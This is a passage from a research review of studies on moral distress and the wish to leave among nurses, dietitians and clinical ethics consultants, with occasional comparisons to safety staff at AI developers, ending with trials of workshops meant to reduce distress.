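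Kim, Kim and Oh (2023), in *Impact of ethical climate, moral distress, and moral sensitivity on turnover intention*, found a similar pattern among 123 haemodialysis nurses in South Korea. Turnover intention correlated with moral distress (0.46) and ethical climate (−0.55), and parts of both questionnaires still predicted it when the researchers analysed the two together.

Two Saudi surveys found a weaker link. *Moral Distress and Turnover Intention Among Nurses in Saudi Arabia* (Alharbi and Hakamy, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.33 among 160 nurses in intensive care, oncology and emergency departments. *Linking Work Environment to Turnover Intention* (Alrashedi, Almaslamani and colleagues, 2026) reports the same correlation among 188 emergency nurses at four hospitals. Distress therefore accounts statistically for about 11 percent of the variation in turnover intention in each sample, compared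 with 27 percent in Baltimore.

Alrashedi and colleagues also estimated how much of the link between a poor work environment and wanting to leave runs through moral distress. Their measure of the environment covered staffing, managers' support, relations with physicians and nurses' say in hospital affairs. Nurses whose environment was one standard deviation better averaged 0.251 standard deviations less distress. Among nurses with equally good environments, those with one standard deviation more distress averaged 0.202 standard deviations more turnover intention. Multiplying the two gives 0.051 for the path through distress, about 12 percent of the total link of 0.442 between environment and turnover intention. Nurses apparently want to leave understaffed departments with unhelpful managers even when they aren't morally distressed.

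A similar calculation from the Baltimore correlations gives a share of about 40 percent. The shares may differ because the Baltimore questionnaire was specifically about ethical decisions, which are more closely related to moral distress than staffing is. Both calculations also assume that the environment affects distress and that distress affects intention, but a single survey cannot confirm that order.

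*Moral Distress and Intention to Leave Current Position Among Registered Dietitians* uses data from 183 Swedish dietitians to estimate how much the odds of considering leaving rise with moral distress, which correlations don't show. The 34 who were considering leaving had a median MMD-HP score of 120, compared with 62 for the other 149. Each extra point multiplied the odds of considering leaving by 1.016 (95 percent confidence interval 1.008 to 1.023), after the researchers adjusted for experience, education and whether people worked in primary or specialist care.

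The odds ratio of 1.016 applies to a single point on a scale of 432. Over the 58 points between the two medians, the odds of considering leaving multiply by 1.016⁵⁸, or about 2.5 (about 1.6 to 3.7 at the ends of the confidence interval). The probability rises by a smaller factor. If a dietitian who scored 62 had a 15 percent chance of considering leaving, one who scored 120 would have a chance of about 31 percent. The researchers also found signs that the odds do not rise at a constant rate, so 2.5 may be too high for some parts of the scale and too low for others.

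### Which kinds of distress go with wanting to leave

Situations that distress nurses less can be more closely related to wanting to leave. Kim and colleagues surveyed haemodialysis nurses about five categories of distress. Futile care had the highest average score (6.7 out of 16) but the weakest correlation with turnover intention (0.27). Distress over physicians' practice averaged only 3.1 but had the strongest correlation (0.53). Nurses may expect some futile treatment in any dialysis unit, but they could get away from a particular physician by moving to another hospital. If so, safety staff might tolerate dangers that every AI developer faces but leave over their own managers' conduct.

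In studies from the pandemic, intention to leave was linked more to problems with the organization. *Correlates of turnover intention among nursing staff in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Tolksdorf, Tischler and Heinrichs, 2022) reviewed 19 studies, two of which measured moral distress directly. In the first, Petrișor and colleagues surveyed 79 intensive care nurses in Romania. Those who intended to leave had more distress overall, but only system-related distress distinguished them from the rest, not distress related to patients or the team. In the second, Sheppard and colleagues surveyed 129 nurses at a hospital in Virginia and found that perceived problems with the work environment multiplied the odds of intending to leave by about 9.

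Neither result is precise. The confidence interval for Sheppard's odds ratio runs from 3 to 26. Petrișor's p-value for system-related distress was 0.042, but the study tested three types of distress. Even if none were related to leaving, at least one p-value would be that low about 12 percent of the time, treating the tests as independent. With only 79 nurses, the study could also have missed a real relationship between patient-related distress and leaving.

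Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Distress, Moral Resilience, and Organizational Factors in Predicting Consideration of Leaving*, found that distress about patients was linked to considering leaving. They surveyed 268 nurses in infectious isolation wards in China, of whom 104 had considered leaving a post because of moral distress. Their three statistical models used 20 scores for each nurse, covering types of moral distress, moral resilience, moral courage, social support and ethical climate. All three models relied most on the scores for distress over harm to patients' interests and the ability to cope with moral adversity. The median score for distress over harm to patients was 11 among nurses who had considered leaving and 0 among the others.

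The models were moderately accurate. Given one nurse who had considered leaving and one who had not, they would assign the higher risk to the first about 75 percent of the time. The finding about coping may be partly circular, because it comes from a moral resilience scale that overlaps with moral distress.

How often nurses face a difficult situation seems to matter more to whether they intend to leave than how upsetting they find it. Larsman, Pousette and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical value conflicts in healthcare and their effects on nurses’ health*, surveyed 1,817 nurses at six Swedish hospitals about 19 situations, such as having to choose between patients because the hospital was too full. Turnover intention had a correlation of 0.34 with how often nurses faced conflicts over resources, 0.29 with how often they faced conflicts over rules, hierarchy and colleagues, and only 0.12 with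 how stressful they found all these conflicts. Ethical climate shows a similar pattern, and both results favour making such situations rarer over making staff less sensitive to them.

### People who left and people who only considered it

Some surveys ask whether people have ever left a position because of moral distress. In the Brazilian study of 322 palliative care workers, Beltrão and colleagues found an average moral distress score of 66 among those who had never considered leaving for that reason, 120 among those who had considered it but stayed, and 127 among those who had left. The paper reports a statistically significant difference between those who stayed after considering it and those who left. This is hard to believe, because the gap is only 7 points and the scores in each group ranged over more than 350.

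These averages do not show how distressed the leavers were when they resigned, because all of them completed the questionnaire after they had found or returned to work in palliative care. If leaving had solved the problem, we might expect their scores to be closer to those of people who had never considered leaving. They may have carried moral residue with them, moved to a job with the same problems, or been unusually sensitive to begin with. Because the MMD-HP sets no time period, some may also have been describing their old job.

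Chen, Lillemoe and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern at a Texas cancer center in *Prevalence and Risk Factors of Moral Distress Among Surgeons Specialized in Oncology*. Surgeons who had left a position over moral distress had a median score of 58, almost the same as those who had never considered leaving (57). Those who had considered it but stayed had a median of 112. Only three surgeons had left, with scores ranging from 28 to 251, which is too little data to conclude that leaving helped.

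Four of these surveys also make it possible to work out how many of the people who had ever considered leaving over moral distress went on to do so:

| Sample | Considered leaving but stayed | Left a position | Leavers as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian palliative care workers | 136 | 80 | 37% |
| Swedish dietitians | 58 | 28 | 33% |
| Cancer surgeons in Texas | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| Isolation-ward nurses in China | 102 | 2 | 2% |

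The Chinese nurses may have had fewer other jobs to go to, though Li and colleagues did not measure this. All four percentages are probably too low, because the surveys reached only people still working in the field.

The wording of these questions also creates some of the correlation with distress. Someone who has never felt moral distress can hardly have considered leaving because of it, so people who answer yes are bound to score higher on average. Tolksdorf and colleagues excluded studies from their review if the question about leaving named a cause other than the pandemic. The Baltimore, Korean and Saudi surveys avoid this problem because they asked about leaving without mentioning a reason.

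### How well intention predicts departure

Many more nurses say they intend to leave than actually leave. *Relationships Between Nurses' Personal and Professional Characteristics and Career Decision Regret* cites a meta-analysis by Mafula and colleagues that put turnover intention at 38.4 percent and actual turnover at 15.2 percent. If both figures described the same nurses over the same period, at most 40 percent of those who intended to leave did so, and fewer if some of the leavers had not said they intended to. This is only a rough guide, because the figures may well come from different nurses and periods.

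Some of the gap comes from how researchers define intention. *A study on the relationship between work stress and turnover intentions* reports that estimates for intensive care nurses range from 11 to 76 percent. A person can have "thoughts about leaving", the wording used in the Baltimore survey, without planning to leave. Larsman and colleagues also asked whether nurses were actively looking for another job and whether they would leave as soon as possible, which are probably better signs that someone is about to leave.

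Despite the gap between intending to leave and leaving, intention is a useful warning. Earlier research cited in *Impact of Job Demands and Resources on Nurses' Burnout and Occupational Turnover* found that it predicted actual turnover better than other variables. *Exploring the Predictors of Nurses' Turnover Intentions Through Neural Network Modeling* acknowledges a notable gap but describes intention as the most immediate indicator of departure. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, the NEXT study found that about six months pass between forming the intention and leaving, so an employer who hears about it early has some time to respond.

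Each step between distress and departure weakens the relationship. Suppose intention to leave had a correlation of 0.4 with actual departure (a figure chosen only for illustration) and distress affected departure only through intention. The correlation between distress and departure would then be 0.4 times the correlation between distress and intention, or about 0.21 using the Baltimore result and 0.13 using the Saudi ones. An effect of this size could still lead many nurses to leave a large hospital, but distress scores would poorly predict which nurses will resign.

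### Studies that followed people over time

Maunder and colleagues (2023) surveyed hospital staff in Toronto six times between September 2020 and February 2022 for *The relationship between moral distress, burnout, and considering leaving a hospital job*. They measured moral distress in the spring of 2021 and, about nine months later, asked staff whether they were considering leaving their job or healthcare altogether. Among patient-facing staff, 5 percent of those with minimal earlier distress were considering leaving, compared with 35 percent of those with medium distress and 38 percent of those with high distress. The difference between minimal and high distress remained after the researchers adjusted for age, type of job, and two components of burnout: exhaustion and detachment from patients.

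This is better evidence than a single survey, because the researchers measured distress before they asked about leaving. But only 22 of the patient-facing staff had minimal distress in the spring, so the 5 percent probably represents one person. The medium- and high-distress groups did not differ reliably, which may mean that the important difference is between having almost no moral distress and having some. The researchers asked about leaving only in the final survey, so some participants may have wanted to leave before anyone measured their distress.

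Larsman and colleagues avoided that last problem by measuring turnover intention twice, a year apart, in 965 of the Swedish nurses. They tested whether ethical conflicts in the first survey predicted intention in the second among nurses who had started with the same level of intention. The estimated effect of reporting more conflicts over resources than colleagues on the same unit was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers do not report an effect on later turnover intention for any other kind of conflict. Conflicts over resources did predict more burnout a year later, though, so the method could detect some effects.

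The Swedish result is evidence against the idea that distress steadily increases the wish to leave, but it does not rule out an effect. If years of ethical conflicts had already made nurses want to leave by the first survey, adjusting for their intention at that point would remove the effect the researchers were looking for. The pandemic also began between the two surveys, and about a quarter of the nurses worked on another unit for part of the year.

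Neither of these studies recorded departures. A smaller American project recorded both departures and several categories of moral distress. Nurses at four Midwestern hospitals answered a short survey twice a week for six weeks in the winter of 2019–20. They reported whether they had felt distress because of a constraint, a conflict, a dilemma, uncertainty or "tension", which meant feeling unable to share their beliefs. Conflict was the most common category at the start, and tension was the most intense. The researchers asked 3, 6 and 12 months later whether each nurse still worked on the same unit. They also treated a deactivated hospital email address as a departure, which let them count people who resigned without answering another survey.

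Of the 246 nurses who began the project, only 80 completed three or more surveys. With so few participants, the researchers could reliably detect a difference in turnover between groups only if it was about 31 percentage points or larger. Few nurses left, so a difference that large was unlikely, and the project could not show whether any category of distress leads people to quit.

Larger studies of this kind are possible. Murrells, Robinson and Griffiths (2008), in *Is satisfaction a direct predictor of nursing turnover?*, followed 3,669 newly qualified nurses in England for three years to test whether job satisfaction and intentions predicted who was working as a nurse. A study of moral distress would need far fewer. Suppose that 20 percent of the more distressed half of nurses leave within a year, compared with 10 percent of the less distressed half. About 400 nurses would be enough to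 detect this difference at the usual standards of 80 percent power and 5 percent significance. Larsman and colleagues had more than twice that number, and payroll records could have shown who left.

### Does moral distress cause people to leave?

People who have already decided to quit may report more distress, which could account for some of the link between distress and leaving. Burnout could also come before moral distress. In Toronto, Maunder and colleagues found that staff who felt more detached from patients in the autumn of 2020 reported more moral distress the following spring, and that this distress predicted more burnout later. They suggest a vicious circle in which exhausted people are less able to cope with moral strain. They acknowledge that if burnout and distress were both present throughout, the apparent order could depend only on when the survey measured each.

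Workload and pay are the most obvious confounders, meaning causes that could affect both distress and leaving. Overwork is a reason to quit in itself, and the MMD-HP also counts it as a source of moral distress. Both the dietitian study and Alharbi and Hakamy adjusted for education and experience but not for workload or pay. Alharbi and Hakamy also cite a national survey in which 53.7 percent of Saudi nurses intended to leave, and low salary was the factor most strongly associated with that intention. The survey did not measure moral distress, so it cannot show whether distress would still be linked to intending to leave among nurses with equal pay.

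The better-controlled studies suggest that confounding explains part of the link between moral distress and leaving. Among the Saudi emergency nurses, Alrashedi and colleagues found an unadjusted correlation of 0.33, which fell to a standardized effect of 0.20 after they accounted for age, nationality, experience and the work environment, including staffing. In China, Li and colleagues added monthly income and night shifts to one of their models, and distress over harm to patients remained one of its two most important predictors. But they asked only about leaving because of moral distress, so pay was unlikely to explain the answers.

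A quarter of the Brazilian palliative care workers and 15 percent of the Swedish dietitians said that they had left a position because of moral distress. This is some evidence for a causal effect, since they presumably knew something about why they resigned. But they may have had several reasons and remembered the most honourable one, and a questionnaire that has just listed 27 distressing situations makes that reason easy to think of.

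A third problem is that the most distressed people may already have left, so surveys of current staff could miss a real effect. Imagine a hospital with 100 nurses, 20 of them highly distressed. Over a year, 10 of those 20 leave, as do 8 of the other 80. The highly distressed nurses were therefore five times as likely to leave. But a survey at the end of the year would reach only the 82 who stayed, and 12 percent of them would be highly distressed, down from 20 percent. The distressed nurses who remained might also have the strongest reasons to stay, such as a mortgage or a work visa, which could weaken the relationship between distress and the intention to leave.

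Following people over time does not help if researchers exclude those who move. Larsman and colleagues excluded the 65 nurses who had changed units between their two surveys (6 percent of those who answered both), and anyone who had left the hospitals was unlikely to answer the second. Their finding of no effect on turnover intention therefore applies only to nurses who stayed on the same unit. An AI company that surveyed only its current safety staff would also miss the people who had left. The problem would be worse in a small team, where two or three departures could remove most of the distress from the results.

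Moral distress probably causes some health workers to leave, because the link remains after several adjustments and many leavers name it as their reason. The simple correlations of 0.33 to 0.52 are likely to overstate its effect on the wish to leave, since poor working conditions contribute to both the distress and the wish. No one knows how many departures it causes, and even a rough estimate would be a guess without a large study that includes the people who left.

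## Interviews with clinical ethics consultants

A clinical ethics consultant's job is closer to that of safety staff than a nurse's is, but researchers have studied consultants much less. Most of the evidence on how the work affects them comes from a few dozen interviews, some small surveys and consultants' own accounts.

### What consultants do and who pays them

A consultation starts when a clinician, patient, relative or administrator asks for help with an ethical question about a particular patient. The consultant reads the medical records, talks to the people involved and brings them together to discuss the options. According to *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*, draft standards from the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, most of the consultant's advice concerns procedure, such as trying to reach the patient's daughter or holding another family meeting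 in a week. Under these standards, consultants should recommend against an unethical plan but should not push their personal preference among acceptable options. The decision belongs to the patient, a surrogate, the treating clinicians or an administrator, depending on the question.

*Data on Ethics Programs Fill Knowledge Gap* (2021) reports that 97 percent of 600 surveyed American hospitals had an ethics program. Some hospitals have full-time consultants, while others rely on volunteers or on physicians who fit the work around their own patients. In The GOSH Bioethics Podcast's *A conversation with Anna Goff, Clinical Ethics Fellow, Weill Cornell Medicine* (2025), Goff says that most American consultants work for the hospital or for a university that contracts them out to it.

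A consultant who recommends against a surgeon's plan is criticizing a colleague, and the same hospital often employs them both. Safety staff who advise against a release are in a similar position. But someone usually asks the consultant to step in, and many disputes are between a family and the clinicians and don't involve the hospital's policies. Safety staff more often have to raise the problem themselves, and the plan they object to is their employer's.

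### What 34 consultants described

Goff, Michie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 American consultants between May and September 2023 for *The Emotional Impact of Clinical Ethics Work on Clinical Ethicists*. Goff had trained on a consultation service in Cleveland and wanted to know whether others found the work as hard as Goff did. The team sent a short questionnaire to a professional mailing list, received about 100 replies, and picked roughly ten people at random. They chose the rest to cover a range of backgrounds, after noticing that people with different training sometimes answered differently.

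The analysis produced four themes. Certain features of the work strongly affect consultants' emotions, as does confusion about their role. The way a hospital organizes its ethics service also shapes their experience, and they cope in various professional and personal ways. Goff told the medical journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that participants described sadness, anger, grief and helplessness. One thought that a consultant could no more avoid being affected than a farmer could avoid sunburn. Cases that resembled something in a consultant's own life were especially hard. Several participants with young children struggled with cases involving children of a similar age, and one who had recently lost a loved one to suicide had to advise on a patient who had attempted it.

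The confusion about roles was partly about who was making the decision. Most participants described themselves as advisers, as the professional standards require. But some expected clinicians to follow whatever they recommended, so they felt as if they were deciding. This is almost the opposite of moral distress, because the burden comes from having more influence than the job description suggests. Goff also worries about "role creep", in which hospitals put consultants in situations their training has not prepared them for.

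Isolation was worst for people who were the only consultant at their hospital. Colleagues in palliative care and psychiatry gave them some support, but Goff found this was not quite the same as talking to someone who did the same work and saw the same problems repeatedly. Many participants named fellow consultants as a major source of support, and contact with consultants at other hospitals helped those who had none nearby. Goff values even small forms of support, such as having a mentor to walk back to the office with after a difficult case.

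These interviews are good evidence that consultants in different kinds of hospital have such experiences, but they don't show how common the experiences are, because the researchers looked for variety and anyone who had left the field was less likely to be reading its mailing list. Goff had also experienced the distress being studied. In The Hastings Center's *Turning Lemons into Lemonade*, Goff acknowledges that this could have biased the interpretation, but sees it mostly as an advantage because outsiders find the work hard to understand.

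### Is an overruled adviser's distress "secondary"?

Participants often spoke of moral distress, but Goff and colleagues doubted that the term always fitted. Consultants do not care for patients directly, so the researchers reasoned that they are not the ones prevented from giving the right care. They proposed the term "secondary moral distress", by analogy with secondary traumatic stress, in which people who were not directly traumatized show signs of trauma. For example, a nurse may be distressed at having to continue a futile treatment, and a consultant who supports the nurse may become distressed as well.

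The term suits that example, but it is less convincing when the consultant has told the team to stop the treatment and the team carries on. The narrow definition of moral distress, which Amos, Whitehead and Epstein (2024) use in *Moral Distress Consultation Services*, doesn't require the person to touch the patient. The overruled consultant believes the treatment is wrong but lacks the authority to stop it, much like Bennett's nurse who objected to unnecessary blood tests. The nurse may also have to draw the blood, which could make the distress worse.

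One could reply that a consultant's job is only to advise, so a consultant whose advice the team heard and rejected has done the job. On this view, the consultant would be constrained only if someone interfered with the advice itself, for example by asking for it after the decision. Such interference does seem to happen. *Ethicists in Catholic Health Care* (Hamel, 2015) reports a 2014 survey in which some ethicists complained that their organizations turned to them at the last minute or as a last resort.

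The reply is most convincing for consultants who have no view of their own about the outcome. According to *Who am I to Say?* (2026), consultants now largely keep their personal moral judgments out of a case and negotiate conflicts between other people. A consultant who has led a fair discussion of three acceptable options has little reason for distress when the family picks one. But under the ASBH standards, consultants should also recommend against unethical plans. If such a recommendation is rejected, the consultant's moral judgment has been overridden, and the consultant seems to have been constrained as well as the nurse.

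An overruled adviser can therefore suffer ordinary moral distress. "Secondary" seems a better word for distress that consultants pick up from the people they support. Goff and colleagues claim only that the term applies at least some of the time, so they may not disagree with this.

Some experiences that consultants describe fit neither term. Goff's essay includes a fictionalized case of a critically ill young woman who would either die or wake from surgery to a completely different life. The clinicians were unsure what to do, and nothing Goff could say would change the patient's situation. There was no better option for anyone to block. Campbell and colleagues' broad definition might count this as moral distress, but the narrow one would not.

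Nobody has measured how much of consultants' distress comes from each source. Ordinary moral distress is probably more common among safety staff than secondary moral distress, because their job is to judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous.

### Feelings during and after a difficult case

Dahò (2025), in *Emotional Responses in Clinical Ethics Consultation Decision-Making*, surveyed 52 consultants from the United States and ten European countries, out of about 80 contacted by email. Each described one real case they had found "challenging" and answered open questions about how they felt during and after the deliberation. Forty-four percent of the cases involved terminally ill patients.

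About 77 percent reported mainly negative emotions during the deliberation, and 21 percent mentioned positive or neutral ones. (The percentages match 43 answers better than 52, so some participants may have skipped the question.) Of the 66 negative emotions, 15 were frustration, 12 sadness and 11 anger. Distress came up only four times and helplessness three, although a consultant whose advice nobody follows might well describe either feeling as frustration. Dahò asked for a challenging case, and people tend to remember the cases that affected them most, so the 77 percent doesn't apply to consultations in general.

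Dahò's abstract also reports that 45 percent of participants had feelings of inadequacy or remorse, but this figure is better understood as the share who could think of something they should have done better. The question was whether they had ever felt that they handled the case incorrectly and, if so, what they would have done differently. One participant, for example, would have arranged more meetings with the patient's family. When Dahò asked directly about regret, 22 percent said they felt some. Dahò suggests that people avoid admitting regret even in anonymous surveys, so this figure could be too low. Asked whether they would confirm their decision now, 80 percent said yes, 12 percent were unsure and 5 percent would have changed it.

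These answers concern the consultants' own conduct, so they are closer to guilt than to moral distress. Dahò asked participants about their "final decision", although consultants usually only advise, and did not ask whether anyone had overruled them. The survey therefore can't show whether being overruled is what upsets consultants.

Once the case was over, the share of consultants reporting negative emotions fell to 42 percent, and those emotions were less intense. Positive or neutral feelings, most often satisfaction and relief, were reported by 46.5 percent. Goff's participants also found the work fulfilling, especially when they helped find a solution or supported people through a hard decision. In Hamel's survey, 44 percent of the ethicists said the most satisfying part of their work was consultations and helping others resolve difficult issues. Difficult cases seem to be a source of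 both strain and satisfaction, so a hospital that kept its consultants away from such cases to protect them might also remove a reason to stay.

### On-call limits and second consultants

Some of Goff's participants worked at hospitals that limited consultants to two consecutive weeks on call. Other hospitals had several consultants on call at once or assigned a team to complex cases. Goff considers these arrangements very helpful to consultants and thinks they could also improve the advice.

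Five professors at Baylor College of Medicine act as ethics consultants for Houston Methodist Hospital. One of them, Ryan Dougherty, described their system to the medical publisher Relias Media. A different consultant is on call each week, with a second one as support. The second consultant takes some of the cases if there are too many, and is available to talk through the reasoning in a hard case or listen to a colleague who needs to vent. A hospital with only one consultant could not copy this without hiring someone or finding a partner elsewhere.

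Ruchika Mishra, who directs the bioethics program at Sutter Health in California, recommends arranging cover during time off so that consultants can stop thinking about work. Such cover may be important because some consultants are on call around the clock for up to a week.

At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, the ethics team tried online drop-in sessions with a psychologist, but few people came. The team now stays behind for 10 to 15 minutes after each case review to check that everyone is all right. Joe Brierley, who directs the hospital's bioethics center, says on The GOSH Bioethics Podcast that people like these conversations but that he has "no idea" whether they do any good.

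No trial has tested the other arrangements either, and nobody has published a comparison of consultants' distress or departures before and after a hospital introduced one. The support comes from people who use or run these systems, and they may be right. A second consultant probably makes the job less lonely, and a limit on weeks on call probably gives people time to recover. But neither gives consultants more say over what happens to a patient, so any benefit would probably be greatest for exhaustion and secondary moral distress.

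### Pay and job security

Wasserman, Brummett and Navin (2023), in *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for*, surveyed 133 American consultants in the autumn of 2020. The 46 full-time consultants who gave a salary earned about $136,000 a year on average, but roughly a quarter of the whole sample did ethics work unpaid. Physicians were especially likely to be unpaid. Consultants handled an average of 8.5 cases a month, and 71 percent were on call on some evenings or weekends, for an average of almost 16 days a month. The sample probably overrepresents academic hospitals, so consultants elsewhere may have quite different pay and working conditions.

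Dougherty says there is no standard for the hours or pay consultants should expect, so each one has to negotiate with their hospital. Some also feel they have to keep proving their worth. In Hamel's survey, 45 percent of ethicists said their greatest challenge was having influence and getting leaders to value them. Only 31 percent belonged to the senior leadership team, and 41 percent had no part in major decisions such as budgets and joint ventures.

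Ethics consultants can lose their jobs even when hospital leaders respect them. *Ethicists May Face Cuts in FTEs, Less Protected Ethics Time* (Kusterbeck, 2024) describes a hospital that cut an ethics program dating from the 1990s. The program had two full-time consultants and a coordinator, and handled more than 400 consultations a year. According to Sarah Russe, who worked there, the consultants had close relationships with the hospital's leaders and had developed measures to show how they supported the hospital's goals. Russe attributes the cut to financial pressure and doesn't think the consultants could have prevented it.

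Budgets for ethics consultation are difficult to defend because the main benefit, better decisions, does not appear in the accounts. Accreditation gives these budgets only limited protection. Wasserman and colleagues explain that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires a process for dealing with ethical issues but not a consultation service. A hospital could therefore replace its paid consultants with a volunteer committee and still comply.

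This insecurity could make consultants reluctant to challenge the people who fund them, though none of these studies tested that. Goff's impression is that hospital employees feel reasonably protected if someone outside becomes angry about their advice, but losing their own employer's support is a different risk.

### No distress score and no departure rate

Clinical ethics consultants are the group that most resembles safety staff, but no published study appears to have measured their moral distress with the MMD-HP, the Moral Distress Thermometer or any comparable scale, or counted how many leave each year. It is therefore impossible to say whether they are more distressed than nurses or more likely to quit.

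*Ethical Challenges Experienced by Clinical Ethicists during COVID-19*, an interview study, is the closest thing to a measurement of distress among clinical ethics consultants. Ulrich and colleagues (2022) interviewed 23 American consultants between November 2020 and April 2021 and identified "endemic" moral distress as one of five themes. This suggests that distress was widespread during the pandemic, but the study does not give a rate, and part of the consultants' job was to support distressed clinicians. Moral distress has been studied just as little among members of committees that review medical research. *Exploring views of South African research ethics committees on pandemic preparedness* found no earlier literature on it.

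The closest figure on departures comes from Hamel's survey, in which 29 percent of ethicists expected to work in the role for only another one to five years. Most of them may have been planning to retire, since 39 percent of respondents were 60 or older. The figure also covers only plans to leave, which among nurses differ greatly from actual departures.

Individual stories do show that some consultants leave because of the job. Dougherty knows people who quit fellowships and careers in ethics because the burden was too great for the pay. A nurse who commented on Goff's essay had helped to lead a hospital's consultation service without any extra hours for the work. The nurse repeatedly asked for four more hours a week, but the director refused. The nurse also worked too few hours to have a legal right to family leave, and resigned to care for a dying parent. Neither account mentions a hospital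 ignoring ethical advice. Poor working conditions may be enough to drive consultants away, as they seem to be for many nurses.

A basic study of departures would not be hard to run. The mailing list that Wasserman and colleagues used has around 1,000 subscribers, though not all are consultants. If 200 consultants agreed to report after a year whether they were still in the job, and 15 percent had left (an invented figure), the result would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points, provided that those 200 were typical and the researchers reached the people who had left. Asking the Moral Distress Thermometer's single question at the start would also show whether the most distressed consultants were more likely to leave, although 30 departures would reveal only a fairly large difference.

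## Trials of ways to reduce moral distress

Hospitals have tried to reduce moral distress with workshops, discussion groups, writing exercises, mindfulness courses and special consultation services. Nearly all of these help staff deal with a constraint that stays in place. Researchers have rarely tested removing the constraint itself.

The best overview is an evidence gap map, a chart of which remedies researchers have studied and which they have not, that Lang-Illievich and colleagues published in September 2026. They screened almost 10,000 records and found 32 studies of structured attempts to influence moral distress, 20 of them American. They sorted the studies by type of remedy and by whether it acts at the source, around the distressing event (for example, by teaching nurses how to raise an objection), or afterward.

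| Type of remedy | At the source | Around the event | Afterward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Ethics deliberation or consultation | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Reflective or narrative methods, such as writing | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Debriefing and case discussion | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Resilience and mindfulness | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changes to rules or structures | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
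| Rounds with several professions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1** | **24** | **7** | **32** |

Of the 32 remedies, 27 targeted individuals or teams and only five targeted the whole organization. Those five were three consultation services, a change in hospital policy, and a toolkit for Canadian care homes that had to isolate residents with dementia. In the toolkit study, staff reported whether they used the toolkit rather than how distressed they were.

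These remedies poorly match nurses' complaints. In the surveys, nurses mostly blamed staffing, resources and treatment decisions, but none of the 32 studies has extra staff as its main remedy. The mismatch may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because Lang-Illievich and colleagues included only studies with an explicit link to moral distress. They would have missed a hospital that hired more nurses and tracked only resignations. Three other studies tried to remove constraints as a secondary aim, and counting them would raise the number that addressed the source of distress from one to four.

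Lang-Illievich and colleagues suggest a practical reason for the pattern, which is that a researcher can run a workshop on one ward and survey the nurses before and after it within a single grant. Changing who has authority over treatment takes longer and needs the agreement of people who may not want to give up their authority.

### What the studies found

Twenty-one studies measured moral distress directly and gave a usable result. Eight found a statistically significant reduction, four found a mixed pattern, eight found no significant change and one found an increase. If all 21 remedies had been useless and nothing else had affected the scores, we would expect about one significant result in either direction, so eight reductions are too many to be due to chance. But something other than the remedies may have lowered the scores.

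The design of each study affects how far we can rule that out. Three of the nine studies with a comparison group found a reduction (two of the four randomized trials and one of the five non-randomized studies), as did five of the 12 studies without one. These numbers are too small to show that weaker designs give more favorable results, but five of the eight studies that found a reduction only compared participants before and after the intervention.

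One problem with such studies is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be closer to average the next time. Suppose a hospital has 80 nurses. Half of them usually score 5 on the Moral Distress Thermometer, and half usually score 3. In any two weeks, half of each group have a bad time and score 2 points above their usual level, while the rest score 2 points below it. The hospital surveys everyone and sends the nurses who scored 7 to a workshop. These are the 20 nurses who usually score 5 and have just had a bad two weeks. By the next survey, half of the 20 have had another bad two weeks and score 7 again, and the other half score 3. Their average has fallen from 7 to 5, as it would have without the workshop.

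A randomized control group solves this problem. If the hospital had sent a random ten of the 20 to the workshop, we would expect both groups of ten to drop to about 5 even if the workshop had no effect. Only a further drop among those who attended would be evidence that the workshop worked.

An Iranian trial that is not in the gap map gives an idea of how large regression to the mean can be. Dehghani, Sobhanian and Faseleh Jahromi (2022) recruited 53 nurses who already had moderate to high distress for *The effect of communication skills training on nurses' moral distress*. On a scale from 0 to 336, the untrained group's average fell from 178 to 172 during the trial. Regression to the mean could explain this 6-point fall, but so could chance. The problem may therefore be modest in some of these studies, but without a control group nobody can tell which ones.

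Studies that find an improvement may also be more likely to be published. A hospital that ran a workshop and saw no improvement has less reason to write it up, and Lang-Illievich and colleagues could not check how often such results go unpublished.

### Workshops and training

The two randomized trials in the map that found a reduction both tested education and took place in Iran. In *Effect of education based on the "4A Model"*, Molazem, Tavakol and colleagues (2013) held a workshop for nurses in cardiac care units. The four steps of the 4A model, which the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses (AACN) introduced in 2004, are to ask whether what you feel is moral distress, affirm that you have a responsibility to respond, assess where the distress comes from, and act. The researchers concluded that the model could reduce moral distress but called for larger trials on other kinds of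 wards.

Abbasi, Ghafari and colleagues randomized 60 nurses at one hospital in Isfahan to a workshop or a control group (*Effect of moral empowerment program on moral distress in intensive care unit nurses*, 2019). The trial registration, *Effect of A Moral empowerment plan on moral distress in intensive care* (IRCT, 2017), describes a two-day workshop of six hours a day. The control group got a pamphlet about the symptoms and consequences of moral distress. Average distress in the workshop group fell from 4.05 to 3.38 after two weeks and 2.64 after a month, while the control group began at 4.12 and ended at 4.04.

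The abstract reports how each group changed from its own starting point, but randomization makes it possible to compare the groups with each other. A rough calculation from the published averages, assuming 30 nurses in each group, gives a difference of 1.4 points between the groups after a month, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.6. So the workshop probably lowered the scores, but the reduction could be anywhere from trivial to more than half of the starting level.

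In both trials, nurses may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Abbasi and colleagues registered their trial as unblinded, and it is hard to see how they could have blinded it, since nurses rate their own distress and know whether they have spent 12 hours in a workshop. A pamphlet doesn't create the same expectations as a workshop. The researchers also registered the trial after recruitment was due to end, and the last survey was only a month after the workshop.

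The trial by Dehghani and colleagues has the most dramatic result. The trained nurses attended four two-hour sessions over a month on topics such as giving feedback to colleagues, managing anger, saying no and talking to patients' families. A month later, their average moral distress score had fallen from 167 to 89. It is hard to believe that eight hours of training caused the whole fall, which is about twice the standard deviation of the starting scores. The questionnaire also includes situations, such as unsafe staffing, that better communication would hardly change. In addition, the paper's text gives 28 trained nurses and 25 untrained ones, but its tables reverse these numbers.

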